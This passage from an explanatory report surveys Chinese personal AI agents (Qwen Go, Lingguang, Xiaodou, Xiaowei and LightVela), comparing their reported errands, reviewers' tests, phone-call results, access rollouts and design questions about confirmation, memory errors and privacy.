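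According to 每日经济新闻, the demonstration showed the agent's actions on screen, and the user could step in or stop it at any time. This protects users who are watching, but much of the appeal of handing over a claim is not having to watch. A pause before a decision better protects users who are away. If 申's account is right, the agent paused at the voucher offer, but no account describes a pause before the settlement.

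### The frying pan, and errands without a reported result

The other reported payment was a price-protection refund, in which a shop pays back the difference if an item's price falls within a set period after purchase. A Taobao customer had heard of the scheme but didn't know how to use it. Qwen Go found the claims page, checked the customer's orders, identified a non-stick frying pan that had become cheaper since the purchase, and obtained a refund of 52 yuan (about $7).

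According to Qwen, the agent compares the protection period, the current price and the amount paid, submits the request, and then confirms the size of the refund and when it will arrive. This is easier than the flight claim because the rules are fixed, nobody has to be persuaded, and Alibaba owns the shop. The agent's main contribution was to check old orders that few people would go through for 52 yuan.

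Reports on 13 October described several more errands:

- phoning Tuhu, a car-service chain, to get a price and book maintenance for a given car, branch and time
- booking a badminton court at a chosen venue, for a chosen length of time and in order of preferred slots
- watching the price of a refrigerator and alerting the user when the total fell below 4,500 yuan, after subsidies, coupons, the trade-in of an old machine, delivery and installation

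每日经济新闻 reports that Qwen Go "tried" to arrange the car and the court, but not whether it succeeded. The refrigerator task is one of the safer errands to delegate because it ends with a message to the user, who still decides whether to buy. The calculation is easy to get wrong, though, because a coupon in the user's account may not apply to that refrigerator model.

These examples are all cases that test users chose to share or functions that Qwen chose to present. They show that the agent can do such things at least once, but not how often it succeeds, because nobody has reported how many attempts failed. If testers had tried 20 claims and only two had succeeded, they could still have shared those two.

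The coverage also offers less independent confirmation than its volume suggests. 紫牛新闻 writes that its reporter tried the product. But its description of Qwen Go querying authorized platforms, comparing options and phoning providers is almost word for word the same as the one in *阿里千问将推出Personal Agent千问Go* (陈, 2026), which the business news outlet Yicai published eight minutes earlier. Both articles probably drew on the same material.

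新立场NewPosition lists the figures that would settle the matter: the completion rate, the average time, how often the agent recovers from a failure, how often a human has to step in, and how many abnormal actions the agent takes. It also cites τ-bench, a 2024 test of agents in simulated shop and airline customer service, which uses a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds 80% of the time, the chance of five successes in a row is 0.8 to the power 5, or about 33%. This lower figure matters more to someone who relies on the agent every week than to someone who files one claim a year.

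### Jiang Guanjun's framework

Jiang Guanjun, who leads AI algorithm work in Alibaba's Qwen division, described the team's technical approach at the China National Computer Congress on 22 October. 爱范儿's *千问蒋冠军：构建Personal Agent技术框架，需要模型、记忆与生态协同推进* (2026) gives a short account of the talk. Jiang said that a true personal agent should create new value and offer proactive service suited to the individual. It needs models, memory and what Jiang called an ecosystem, meaning the services the agent can act through.

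In the flight claim, the model turned a vague complaint into a search and changed channels when the call failed. Services supplied the order history, the customer-service chat and the Alipay account that received the money. The agent made little use of memory because it could find what it needed in old orders. Memory would have helped with the voucher if Qwen Go had already known that this user always prefers cash.

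Jiang's central claim was that a personal agent could in theory solve close to 100% of everyday problems in work, study and life. Jiang thinks this requires better matching the system's abilities to the steps each problem involves. For example, a ride home might need a single request to a service interface, while a disputed refund might need a browser, a phone call and a long chat.

The figure is an upper limit and doesn't measure how well Qwen Go works today. It also depends on other companies giving the agent access, which better coordination inside Alibaba's system can't guarantee. Of the three parts, memory has the least public evidence behind it. 每日经济新闻 judged that the October cases showed an agent carrying out tasks under one person's conditions, but that its ability to learn that person's habits over time was still unproven. The same gap appeared in KnowU-Bench, where even a strong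 model often failed at requests whose right answer depended on the user.

### Launched, or about to launch?

Reports from 13 October disagree about whether Qwen Go had launched, mostly because they were published at different times of day. 申, 每日经济新闻 and 陈 wrote that morning that it was about to launch. Shortly before one o'clock, 三言科技's *千问推出个人AI助理「千问Go！」* (2026) relayed an announcement from Qwen's official account introducing the product. TechNode's *Alibaba prepares Qwen Go personal AI assistant for claims, bookings and shopping* (2026) came out later in the afternoon but drew on the morning's reporting, so it still described Alibaba as "preparing" the assistant.

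"Launched" was also an overstatement, because the announcement opened a waiting list and most people could not yet use Qwen Go. It is part of the Qwen app, not a separate app, and Qwen said it would admit applicants in batches, according to ITBear科技资讯's *千问回应"千问 Go！"传闻* (2026).

Ten days later Qwen added My Apps, which turns a description into a small application, such as a sign-up page for an event or a tool for booking fitness classes. 财经网's *「千问Go!」上线“我的应用”，支持搭建长期、可分享的专属应用* (2026) explains that Meoo, an Alibaba Cloud platform, writes the application, sets up its database and puts it online. With the user's authorization, the application can use personal data from Taobao, Amap, Quark's file storage and the ticketing site Damai. In one example from IT之家's *阿里AI智能体“千问Go！”上线“我的应用”功能* (2026), an application turns a user's old Damai orders into an album of ticket stubs.

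Phone calls were the first Qwen Go feature to open fully. Qwen made them free for everyone on 25 November (程, 2026, *千问Go全面开放免费代打电话服务，支持订餐厅、找快递、寻失物*). The user states whom to call and why, and authorizes the call. Qwen Go can then reserve a private dining room, ask a hotel about lost property or ask a courier where a parcel is. It can also call at a scheduled time, and it reports the result to the user (可, 2026, *千问Go全面开放免费代打电话服务，支持订餐厅、找快递、寻失物*).

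| Part of Qwen Go | What it does | Latest reported access |
|---|---|---|
| Main assistant | Handles requests in the Qwen app | Waiting list, opened 13 October |
| Cloud Pro | Operates a cloud phone and a cloud computer | Invitation only, 25 October |
| My Apps | Builds small applications from a description | Invitation only, 25 October |
| Phone calls | Calls businesses and couriers for the user | Free for everyone, 25 November |

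The calling service alone isn't enough to repeat the flight claim, which depended on operating a booking platform in the cloud. Qwen Go tried to phone during the claim, but the call failed.

Qwen Go identifies itself as an AI on each call, and a screening system blocks requests that appear risky. Disclosure is fair to the person who answers, but it may lead some people to hang up, as businesses often did when they heard a machine on calls from Meta's Muse. Alibaba has an advantage with simple questions, such as where a parcel is, because a courier can answer in one sentence. The announcement didn't include a success rate for the calls.

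### What independent testers found

On 28 October, 程 asked Qwen Go, "Remind me to take vitamin D at 8 every morning." The agent first read its instructions for medication reminders. It then asked for the two missing details together, the dose and how long the reminders should continue. 程 answered one pill a day with no end date, and the agent created the reminder and repeated the settings. Because eight o'clock had already passed, it set the first reminder for the next morning. It also said it would only send a reminder and would not buy the vitamins. The exchange took less than a minute.

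The agent behaved well on an easy task. Asking for everything at once saves the user time, and reading the settings back gives the user a chance to catch a mistake. No other company was involved, so none could refuse or interrupt the agent.

程 also asked for an app in which friends could vote on weekend plans. Qwen Go again held off building it and offered choices about the type of app, extra functions such as splitting the bill, and the visual style. It warned at the outset that real collaboration between several people needs a back-end service, which runs on a server and stores shared data. Five days earlier, Qwen had advertised that My Apps sets up a database by itself, so users may want to check what kind of app they are getting before they send the link to friends.

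On 11 November Alibaba released a preview of a new model, Qwen4-Max. 三北 (2026) tested it inside Qwen Go for the technology site Zhidx in *实测千问4预览版*. The tests included an animation of a pelican on a bicycle and a simulation of a train falling from a broken bridge into water. 三北 found that the model understood instructions well and mostly searched accurately. In more complicated jobs, subtitles didn't always match the video and some details broke the laws of physics. In the pelican animation, for example, the road markings moved the wrong way. The review is informative about the model, but good results on tests like these don't show that an agent can settle a dispute with customer service.

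The independent tests cover reminders, app building and media generation, while the evidence for claims and refunds comes from cases users shared. The October and November announcements included neither a user count nor a completion rate for Qwen Go. Meta has disclosed somewhat more about Muse. 程 reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up by 21 October, that about 25% of users were active daily, and that more than a quarter had completed an order inside the conversation. Those figures measure use and don't show how many orders went wrong.

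### Ant's Lingguang

Alibaba's affiliate Ant released its own personal agent, Lingguang 2.0, on 27 October as an assistant that can "manage things". 程 asked it to look through Alipay bills for forgotten subscriptions and suggest savings. It requested authorization and, after processing for a little over 30 seconds, returned about six months of spending by category, excluding transfers and gifts of money.

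In 霞光AI实验室's *个人Agent上桌，谁先露了怯？* (2026), a reviewer could connect Lingguang to Alipay, email, the phone's calendar and the workplace apps DingTalk and Feishu, but not to WeChat, Douyin or the delivery app Meituan. The reviewer concluded that Lingguang was closer to a work assistant than a household manager. It even had trouble setting an alarm for 14:05 the next day, because the phone's alarm clock accepts a time but no date.

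## ByteDance's assistant: from the Spell project to Xiaodou

Before 24 November 2026, almost everything known about ByteDance's personal agent came from unnamed sources. That day, the company opened Xiaodou to users with an invitation code, and reviewers could try it.

### What unnamed sources said about Spell

Spell's April test date and the phone assistant team's leading role both come from Sina Tech's report of 29 September, which relied on a single unnamed source. According to 凤凰网科技's summary, the source also said that ByteDance had kept the project private partly because of the phone's release, and that the Spell project and the Doubao chat team would share responsibility for the agent ByteDance was now hurrying to release. Wu adds that the April tests were small and that the new product would combine the two teams' technology.

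科创板日报's *豆包将推个人助理产品* (2026) gave much the same account that afternoon. Its last sentence nearly matches the one in 凤凰网科技's summary, so the two reports probably relied on the same person.

Caixin, which had its own sources inside the company, gave the same account of the teams and the hurry in an 11 October report that 凤凰网科技 relayed. But it said Spell started in April, while Sina's source said staff were already testing it that month. Both could be right if the team reused enough of the phone assistant to have something to test within weeks.

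An outlet called 大厂日爆 reported that Doubao's product teams spent the Mid-Autumn holiday rapidly rebuilding a product to match Muse, with a trial version due for internal testing on 30 September. 象先志's *还是别太期待国产Muse了* (2026), a commentary on DoNews, puts the whole job at about six days. The teams could plausibly have repackaged five months of work on Spell in that time, but no source says they did. On 11 November, Bloomberg was still describing the agent as in preparation, according to 爱范儿's *曝字节要做「中国版 Muse」，给豆包造个「超级大脑」* (2026). The public beta opened eight weeks after the reported date for internal testing.

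| Claim | Who reported it | In Doubao's launch announcement? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests of Spell began in April | Sina Tech, from one unnamed source | No |
| The phone assistant team led Spell | Sina Tech and Caixin | No |
| The Doubao chat team joined the work | Sina Tech and Caixin | No |
| ByteDance sped up after Muse | Sina Tech and Caixin | No |
| Staff rebuilt the product in about six days | 大厂日爆 | No |
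| The product is a separate app called Xiaodou | 读佳, eight weeks before the launch | Yes |
| Its features will move into the Doubao app | Doubao | Yes |

### Is Xiaodou the same product as Spell?

The press linked the names Spell and Xiaodou before the launch. IT之家's *消息称豆包AI个人助手产品叫作“小豆”，计划推出独立App* (2026) recapped the Spell story, then cited a report by the outlet 读佳 that the product was called Xiaodou and would have its own app. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly tests standalone Doubao personal assistant app* (2026) identified Xiaodou as the project "previously known internally as 'Spell'".

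ByteDance has not confirmed a link between Spell and Xiaodou. Launch-day coverage in 每日经济新闻 and 紫牛新闻 repeats the company's description of Xiaodou without mentioning Spell. If Sina's source was right about the joint team, the Spell and chat teams probably made Xiaodou together, rather than just renaming Spell. This is an inference from press reports. 读佳 was right about the name and the separate app, which makes its source more credible, but the source could have known the name without knowing how engineers built the product.

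读佳 also reported that ByteDance had settled on the name during the summer, before Muse came out. But at the end of September, TechNode described the name as tentative.

### What ByteDance opened on 24 November

Doubao called Xiaodou an "exploratory product", 每日经济新闻 reported on the day of the announcement. It is a separate app for iPhone and Android. The App Store listing went up the day before and names the developer as 北京春田知韵科技有限公司, according to 凤凰网科技. New users get some free use, and the listing also offers paid plans.

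Access codes for Xiaodou were hard to get. 科技狐's *全网一码难求，豆包小豆究竟咋回事* (2026) explains that each user receives one code to pass on, and the friend who uses it receives one in turn. The number of unused codes therefore can't grow unless ByteDance issues more. Some people built websites to catch codes as they appeared, and others resold them.

The app has four pages. The first is an ordinary chat, the second suggests things the user may want, the third follows tasks over time, and the fourth holds what Xiaodou has stored about the user. According to 北京商报's *豆包旗下AI个人助理小豆开启公测* (2026), the beta's functions include running errands from a one-sentence request, sending unprompted reminders and content, and handling long-term goals.

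Much of what Xiaodou can do depends on its connectors. In the version that 爱范儿's *实测小豆* (2026) tested, users could link contacts, call history, calendar, text messages, location, Douyin and Baidu's file storage. Xiaodou could also connect to Feishu and health data, depending on the device and the user's permission. It had plug-ins for rival companies' services, including ride-hailing through Alibaba's Amap and documents from Tencent, but it may not be able to complete an order through every plug-in listed.

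ByteDance has not connected all of its own apps to Xiaodou. 凤凰网科技's reviewer asked whether Xiaodou could read personal data from five of them, including the news app Toutiao and the video editor Jianying. Xiaodou said the test version had no connectors for these apps, so it could search public information but not the reviewer's viewing history or editing projects. This answer may be wrong, because agents can be mistaken about their own abilities.

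With permission, Xiaodou can point out a price cut, a voucher about to expire or a calendar clash. A user can also set up a standing task in one sentence and later change or pause it. 爱范儿 found ready-made templates for concert ticket alerts, policy announcements, share prices and weekly reports from Feishu. A standing task can, for example, keep checking whether tickets are on sale and send a message only when they are.

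Phone calls are more restricted. 爱范儿 lists restaurant bookings, parcel collection, repairs and cleaning, and travel bookings among the permitted purposes. The user names a business or describes the errand, and Xiaodou finds and checks the number. Users can't type in a number, and Xiaodou won't call private individuals or numbers abroad.

### The cat-food demonstration

ByteDance's launch video includes an example of proactive service. A cat is running low on food, and Xiaodou arranges a new bag. 紫牛新闻's *豆包个人AI助理产品“小豆”开启邀请制公测* (2026) describes the sequence:

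1. Xiaodou remembers that the user opened a bag of cat food.
2. It estimates how much is left from the amount the cat eats each day.
3. It asks whether the user wants more.
4. The user confirms.
5. Xiaodou places the order and sets a reminder for the following month.

The first step is difficult because a shop's order history shows when someone bought a bag, but not when they opened it. Xiaodou probably has to get the opening date from something the user says.

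The estimate is simple arithmetic, but small errors add up. Suppose the bag holds 2 kg and Xiaodou uses an estimate of 60 grams a day for the cat. The bag should last 33 days, and Xiaodou might ask about a new one on day 28. If the cat actually eats 75 grams a day, the bag runs out on day 27, before Xiaodou asks. If the cat eats less than estimated, Xiaodou asks too early.

Asking before buying limits the harm from the second mistake. A user with half a bag left can say no, and has only been bothered by an unnecessary message. The answer could also help Xiaodou correct its estimate of how much the cat eats. If Xiaodou bought first and asked afterwards, the user would have to return a bag because of the same wrong estimate.

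The other tasks in the video also go smoothly. When told to send out the final version of some material before four o'clock, Xiaodou reminds the user and then sends it on time. It calls a restaurant to ask about a table for four, the cost of a meal and the parking fee. To help the user lose 8 kg in three months, it sets up daily calorie records and step reminders.

The company chose these examples, and each leaves out a likely difficulty. In the document errand, for instance, the folder may hold several files with "final" in their names. Buying is also the step with the least independent evidence, since the errands that reviewers describe in detail ended in a file, a reminder or a phone call.

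### Twenty-four videos and a research summary

凤凰网科技's reviewer used Xiaodou for 24 hours and gave it a task involving two ByteDance products. The reviewer asked it to put the Douyin videos they had recently saved or watched into a Feishu table, and to summarize the research on personal agents stored in Feishu.

Just over ten minutes later, Xiaodou returned a table of 24 videos and a summary file. It reported that the table also had a keyword board and a dashboard. To do this by hand, the reviewer would have had to switch between the two apps, copy each link, note the author, title and audience figures, and sort the entries. The reviewer does not say whether every entry was correct or whether Xiaodou missed any videos.

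The test does support ByteDance's main argument for the product, that Douyin, Feishu and Doubao each hold different information about a person. In another case, Xiaodou detected that the reviewer had watched more than 20 videos from a Douyin event for creators. It gathered the rules and the deadline, pointed out that the reviewer's account had been idle for more than seven weeks, and suggested two videos to make. Douyin's ordinary recommendations would probably have been more videos to watch.

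Xiaodou's analysis was weaker where it lacked data. When the reviewer asked it to assess their 16 latest videos, it explained that Douyin's connector did not supply view counts, so it had only likes, saves, comments and shares. It therefore couldn't distinguish a strong result, such as 500 likes from 5,000 views, from a poor one, such as 500 likes from 100,000. It also had no access to how many viewers watched to the end or where they came from. The reviewer found the advice too light for professional use.

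The reviewer had a different problem when running several tasks at once. Xiaodou can work in the background while the user keeps chatting, but finished work arrives in the same stream as the conversation, so the reviewer had to scroll back to find the table and the summary. A separate page lists tasks, but some were missing. Xiaodou suggested labelling tasks, specifying the form of each result in advance and regularly clearing out old items. The reviewer reasonably asked why the user had to do so much to keep track of work that the assistant was meant to manage.

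### The reminder about a finished project

Just after the same reviewer connected Feishu, Xiaodou sent an unprompted message warning that a research project on AI video still lacked five high-priority images. The message listed the missing original posts, the screenshots still to download and the links to recheck.

The reviewer had never mentioned this project to Xiaodou and was impressed at first. But the project was already finished, and nobody had updated the file.

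When the reviewer asked where the reminder came from, Xiaodou said that connecting the account had started a routine background check. It had looked through recent files in Feishu's cloud storage, found a document and a table for the project, and written the reminder from the status of each item. It also displayed what it said were the commands it had used. If that account is accurate, Xiaodou read the file correctly but wrongly assumed that an unfinished table meant an unfinished project.

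People leave files in this state all the time. The reviewer's Feishu account also held abandoned topics and ideas that had seemed good for a day or two. In a normal chat, the model can tell from the user's question which files matter. An agent that starts the conversation has to work that out without a question, and people rarely note in a file that they have lost interest in it.

Xiaodou also gave too much weight to the reviewer's Douyin account about careers, repeatedly offering advice on job hunting and interviews although the account was only a small part of the reviewer's work. 爱范儿's reviewer found a milder version of the problem. After the reviewer logged in with an existing Doubao account, Xiaodou's memory page already described their copywriting, product tests and recent coding experiments, but got some details of the job wrong. Users who check the page can correct such errors in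 plain language.

爱范儿's *豆包加入个人助理之战，未来每个 AI 都想更「懂你」* (2026) explains why this kind of mistake is worse in an agent than in a search engine. People can reword a search that gives bad results, but an agent that has inferred something wrong about its user may apply it to every restaurant booking and calendar entry, and the user may never learn why. In the essay's example, an employee complains late at night about never wanting to do this job again. An agent could take this as a career plan and start sending job advertisements.

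The essay cites a workshop report from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which recommends storing a source, a date and a confidence level with every memory, and separating what the user stated from what the model guessed. Dates would have helped with the video project if the file had gone untouched for some time, but they would not have shown for certain whether the project was still active, because some live projects also sit untouched for a month. Here too, asking would have been easy, and "Is this project still going?" would have been a better first message than a list of five missing images.

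### Reminders that helped

科技狐's reviewer got better results over about two days. One morning Xiaodou read sleep data that an Apple Watch had passed to the phone, noted that the reviewer had slept poorly, and offered advice. A single tap set a reminder to go to bed early. Another time, the reviewer worked late and missed the closing time at a parcel collection point. Xiaodou found the collection notice in the reviewer's text messages and sent a reminder the next day.

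The sleep and parcel reminders were based on better information than the one about the video project. The sleep data was a few hours old, and the text message concerned one parcel, which had either been collected or not. A project file can stay open for months, and its meaning depends on decisions that people make elsewhere. A parcel reminder can still be wrong if a flatmate has already picked up the box.

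Suggesting things to watch or read is even easier, because the user can dismiss a bad suggestion at a glance. 科技狐's reviewer was delighted when Xiaodou suggested add-ons for a truck-driving game. The reviewer followed the game mainly on Bilibili, a rival video site, and had only occasionally come across it on Douyin.

### Five attempts at a phone call

Three reviewers asked Xiaodou to ring a business, five times in all.

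| Reviewer | What Xiaodou was to ask | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 凤凰网科技 | The price and timetable of adult lessons at a swimming pool | Xiaodou declined to call, because enquiries about courses are outside the permitted categories |
| 凤凰网科技 | Whether a restaurant takes phone bookings for two | The restaurant hung up as Xiaodou tried to confirm its name |
| 爱范儿 | Whether a restaurant could seat two or three people at six that evening | The restaurant answered that no booking was needed |
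| 科技狐 | Whether a restaurant required a booking and accepted group-buying vouchers | The restaurant hung up on realizing that the caller was an AI |
| 科技狐 | The same reviewer's enquiry, at a second restaurant | Someone picked up but did not speak |

The successful call lasted about 54 seconds. Xiaodou said it was an AI and was recording the call, and asked about free tables, holding one and leaving the customer's details. It adjusted when the restaurant replied that guests could just turn up. Xiaodou opened in much the same way in the call that 凤凰网科技's restaurant cut short, so the outcome may have depended mostly on who answered the phone.

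When a call failed, Xiaodou still reported the result to 科技狐's reviewer and supplied the restaurant's number so the reviewer could call it themselves. Users can also check a transcript afterwards.

Xiaodou placed four calls and got one answer. Four calls are too few to estimate a success rate. Even if they were a random sample of all Xiaodou's calls, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from under 1% to about 81%. They weren't random, since the reviewers chose the errands and all four calls went to restaurants. A courier or a hotel might respond quite differently.

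The refusal is stronger evidence because it follows from a rule. Other users who ask about swimming lessons will presumably get the same refusal until ByteDance changes the permitted categories.

### Tasks that take longer than a review

As with Qwen Go's refunds, nobody knows how often Xiaodou gets things right, because none of the reviewers counted the good and bad reminders. All three also write about technology and set out to try as many functions as possible. Someone who installs the app and forgets about it might see fewer mistakes or fail to notice them.

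Time limited the reviews more than the number of reviewers did, especially for long-term goals. 爱范儿's reviewer asked Xiaodou for help with bad sleeping habits. After a few multiple-choice questions, they agreed that the reviewer would be asleep by 11:30, get up at about 7:30 and exercise at least three times a week. Xiaodou would report on progress every Monday at nine. Because no health app was connected, Xiaodou suggested that the reviewer describe each day's sleep and exercise in the chat.

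Setup went smoothly, but the review appeared on Tuesday 24 November, the day the beta opened, and the first Monday report wasn't due until the 30th. The review therefore doesn't cover whether the report arrived and was accurate, or whether the reviewer was still sending daily accounts by then. People often give up on such goals, and an agent that relies on their nightly accounts will have little information once they do.

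The same reviewer set up a price watch on a Douyin product. Xiaodou asked for the product, version and target price, but the review doesn't mention receiving an alert. 科技狐 adds that price watches cover only Douyin's own shop. A user waiting for a cheap computer mouse could miss a better offer on Taobao.

The cat-food errand takes about a month to run once, and it takes longer to see whether the estimate improves. By 5 December the beta had been open for 11 days, so no outside user could yet have run the errand from one monthly reminder to the next.

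ByteDance plans to bring Xiaodou's features gradually into Doubao. TechNode's *ByteDance opens invitation-only beta for Xiaodou personal AI assistant* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no date for this or for opening Xiaodou to everyone. Many Doubao users will have less for an agent to read than the reviewers did. Someone who watches Douyin but posts nothing, and who has never used Feishu, has no old project files to cause a false reminder and no use for a table of 24 videos. That person would probably judge the agent on how it handles parcels, prices and phone calls.

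## Tencent's assistants: Xiaowei in WeChat and LightVela in the cloud

Tencent has two personal agents, Xiaowei and LightVela. Xiaowei works inside WeChat, through the mini programs and payment system that people already use there. LightVela runs on Tencent's servers day and night and takes instructions by message. It connects mainly to documents and meetings, so it has few ready-made ways to buy or book anything.

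### Xiaowei's place in WeChat

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on the company's results call for the third quarter of 2025 that WeChat would eventually have an AI agent. According to 南方都市报's *实测微信AI“小微”* (2026), Lau thought WeChat's chats, articles and videos would help the agent understand what a user wants, and its mini programs and payments would let the agent act on it.

On 2 June 2026 the Financial Times reported that WeChat was testing a prototype. Tencent's shares rose 10.46% that day, their biggest one-day gain in more than three years, according to 嗅态's *微信，静悄悄地AI化* (2026). The Straits Times' *Can WeChat become China's killer AI app?* (2026) reports that Tencent confirmed the test later that month.

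The test reached a small group of users on 22 June. Two green dots, like eyes, appeared in the top left corner of WeChat's main screen, and tapping them opened a chat page labelled as a test version. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout* that Tencent was aiming for a full public rollout in the third quarter.

Xiaowei starts in voice mode and reads its answers aloud, though users can also type. It mostly uses WeLM, a language model from WeChat's own team, but uses DeepSeek for some queries. Users can open it from 16 places in the app, including articles, friends' posts and pictures in a chat, so they don't have to describe what they are looking at.

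Xiaowei calls services through a standard protocol that requires two authorizations. It does not read the screen, imitate taps or upload the screen's contents, 南方都市报 reports. Mini programs can offer components that Xiaowei operates in a half-screen panel, according to the developer documents described in 虎嗅's *微信6年来最大改版* (2026). In June, though, most tasks still ended by sending the user to the mini program. WeChat is also opening up to some commands from phone makers' assistants, as Chang (2026) reported in *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent*.

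### From message to payment

南方都市报's reporter asked Xiaowei for a coconut latte from the nearest branch of the coffee chain Luckin, without ice or added sugar. The order went through these steps:

| Step | Who supplies it | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request and finding a branch | Xiaowei | Sends one message |
| Choosing the drink | Xiaowei, after finding that the latte comes only iced or hot | Picks one of three suggestions |
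| Summarizing the order | Xiaowei | Checks it and types "submit order" |
| Placing the order | Meituan's delivery mini program, with the drink already selected | Confirms the address |
| Paying | The payment page inside WeChat | Pays |

"Submit order" only opened Meituan's page, where the reporter could still have backed out. 嗅态 described the same arrangement in October, in which Xiaowei stops at the payment page and the order stays with the company that runs the mini program. A customer whose coffee never arrives would presumably have to complain to Meituan or Luckin.

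In *14亿微信用户的AI助手内测中 “小微”能干啥？*, 王 (2026) describes asking Xiaowei to find and order a beef pizza from Pizza Hut. Xiaowei opened the chain's mini program and stopped at the privacy terms, which 王 had to accept. Each mini program requires this consent the first time Xiaowei uses it.

王 then asked about discounts. Xiaowei found a 34% discount on pizza and 26 coupons in 王's Pizza Hut account, two of them about to expire. It listed the ways of making the pizza, with prices, in the chat. After 王 chose one, it selected that option in the mini program and filled in the home address stored in WeChat, so 王 only had to pay.

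The pizza's list price was 89 yuan (about $13), and the best deal Xiaowei found came to about 90.5 yuan after a saving on delivery. 王 doesn't explain why the 34% discount made so little difference. Pizza Hut was also offering two pizzas for 89 yuan, which 王 thought a human customer would have spotted at once. Xiaowei bought one, as instructed. Someone eating alone might have wanted only one, so the best response would have been to mention the offer and ask which the user preferred.

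Xiaowei can also handle several errands in one request. 南方都市报's reporter asked it to order a coffee, book a ride to the newspaper's office and tell a friend to check whether the delivery had come. Xiaowei asked which of several addresses the reporter meant and found the friend despite a small mistake in the contact name. It put the food and ride mini programs into the same conversation. Each action still needed its own confirmation.

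When 王 asked for a ticket to a comedy show, Xiaowei checked the ticketing service Maoyan. The Guangzhou date had sold out and sales for Chengdu had not begun. After asking about price, Xiaowei set a reminder for noon on 26 June, when the Chengdu tickets would go on sale. This took two minutes, but 王 would still have to compete for the ticket personally.

### What went wrong in the tests

新京报's *发红包、点外卖、代发朋友圈？* (2026) reports several faults in Xiaowei. Some restaurant recommendations came with photos of a different branch. When the reporter tried to send a red packet, a gift of money, the confirmation button stopped responding and the reporter had to type "confirm" instead. When Xiaowei failed to open a mini program, it sent a link and the reporter had to finish the task. These faults wasted time but were unlikely to cost the user money, because the user still had to check the recipient and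 enter a payment password.

Testers disagreed about whether Xiaowei could send messages for the user. On the morning of 23 June, 第一财经's *记者实测微信AI助手* (2026) reported that it could not yet. About two hours later, *实测微信AI 助手“小微”，查账、分析朋友圈...12个场景看懂它的能力和边界* (董, 2026) reported that Xiaowei sent messages after asking for a second confirmation, then supplied a link to the chat so that the user could quickly recall a mistaken message. The testers may have had different versions, since Tencent was releasing the test in stages.

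Xiaowei refused to search a 新京报 reporter's private chat history. It can summarize recent messages in the currently open chat if the user asks. A request such as "find the restaurant Li recommended last month" would probably fail unless the user found the message first.

The services available in June were mostly for food, tickets and travel. 王 could not say whether medical appointments, social insurance or utility bills would follow. These may matter more to older people, who would gain most from an assistant inside an app they already know. People unused to apps may also get stuck at each consent page.

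Xiaowei keeps everything in a single conversation, which 虎嗅's columnist considered simple for a coffee order but likely to cause problems if later messages buried a long task. Xiaodou's reviewer had the same difficulty finding finished work. On 8 July, 钛媒体's *实测微信小微* (2026) called Xiaowei a "shallow bridge" that still needed time to become deeply integrated with WeChat.

As with Qwen Go and Xiaodou, none of the reviews gives a completion rate, and Tencent may have fixed some of the faults since.

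### The third-quarter target

Tencent appears to have missed its third-quarter target for a full rollout of Xiaowei. The quarter ended on 30 September, and 嗅态 still described Xiaowei as a test on 18 October. It is unclear whether Tencent has since opened it to everyone.

嗅态 attributes the slow pace to concerns about privacy, mistaken actions and who is responsible for them. WeChat started by letting AI handle public articles and material users chose to forward. It then let AI read chats stored on the phone and help with posts. After a privacy dispute spread on social media in September, WeChat employees answered the complaints one by one. A fault that affects one user in 10,000 would be a nuisance in a small test, but it would affect more than 100,000 people if every WeChat user used the assistant.

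### One Xiaowei contacts another

In early September WeChat was internally testing Xiaowei AI Social, a feature that lets one user's assistant contact a friend's assistant before the two people talk. TechNode's *WeChat is testing an “AI social” feature that lets two assistants talk* (2026) lists arranging a meal, coordinating schedules and checking preliminary interest as possible uses. The assistants exchange information first, and the users give authorization and make the important decisions. WeChat had not announced who would get the feature or when.

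To arrange a dinner, the assistants would have to exchange details such as free evenings and a convenient part of town. TechNode doesn't specify what an assistant may disclose, or whether the two users see the whole exchange, a summary or only a proposed time.

Those choices affect privacy as well as convenience. Suppose a user is invited to dinner on Thursday and would rather not go. The user could say they were busy, but an assistant that checks their calendar might reply that they are free. The assistant could prevent this by asking the user before each disclosure, but with enough such requests, it would be quicker for the two people to text each other.

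嗅态 distinguishes between handling a transaction for someone and expressing something in their name. A food order succeeds if the food arrives, whoever placed it, but a post written by AI can reduce trust between friends. WeChat's writing aid therefore drafts a post but leaves the user to publish it. 虎嗅's columnist is comfortable with AI suggesting replies but doesn't want it to give likes, because a like means something only if a person gave it. Finding a free evening is close to a transaction, but asking whether someone wants to meet at all is much more personal, and people may not want software to do it.

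### LightVela, a hosted copy of Hermes Agent

Tencent's light cloud team, which offers small servers to developers and small businesses, runs LightVela. LightVela's agent is Hermes Agent, an open-source program from Nous Research. Hermes keeps memories between conversations and runs scheduled tasks. It can also write and improve its own skills, which are reusable instructions for a type of job.

Hermes does not come with an AI model. According to 人人都是产品经理, LightVela users choose one, such as DeepSeek or Kimi, and can switch later without losing the agent's memories, skills or personality.

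LightVela's main benefit is that the user doesn't have to install or maintain anything. *Deploy & Use Hermes Agent on Tencent Cloud Lighthouse* (Labuda, 2026) describes the alternative, in which the user rents a server with at least 2 GB of memory and 30 GB of storage, buys access to a model, sets up Hermes by typing commands and then links a messaging account. Labuda estimates that this takes 15 minutes, which is probably optimistic for anyone who has never used a command line.

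Labuda also warns that Hermes needs full permission to run commands, change files and operate a browser, and advises people to keep it off their main computer. LightVela keeps the agent off the user's computer by running it in Tencent's cloud. This protects the files on that computer, but not the accounts and documents the user connects.

People can use LightVela through its website, WeChat, QQ (Tencent's other messaging app), Feishu, DingTalk and WeCom (Tencent's workplace app). They can start discussing a project with it in WeChat and continue in Feishu. The agent can also send them reminders.

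People use LightVela in WeChat by messaging it as a contact. Unlike Xiaowei, it isn't linked to the rest of the app. Nous Research's *Weixin (WeChat)* says that Hermes connects to a personal account through a bot, and that in most installations only direct messages to the bot work reliably. If LightVela uses the same connection, it probably can't follow a family group chat and note who is bringing what to dinner.

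雷科技's *腾讯版Muse？LightVela新版实测* (2026) found only six connectors in LightVela. They cover Tencent's meeting, document, stock-watching and knowledge-base products, plus Feishu and DingTalk. None is for a shop, ride service or payment app. Tencent advertises LightVela as a household manager as well as a work partner, but its connectors are much better suited to work.

Nous Research has a hosted version of Hermes too. In early November it began a closed test of a phone app that can create and manage agents in its own cloud, according to 智东西's *Hermes Agent手机端要来了！能读取手机数据，内测名额秒没* (2026). The places ran out almost immediately.

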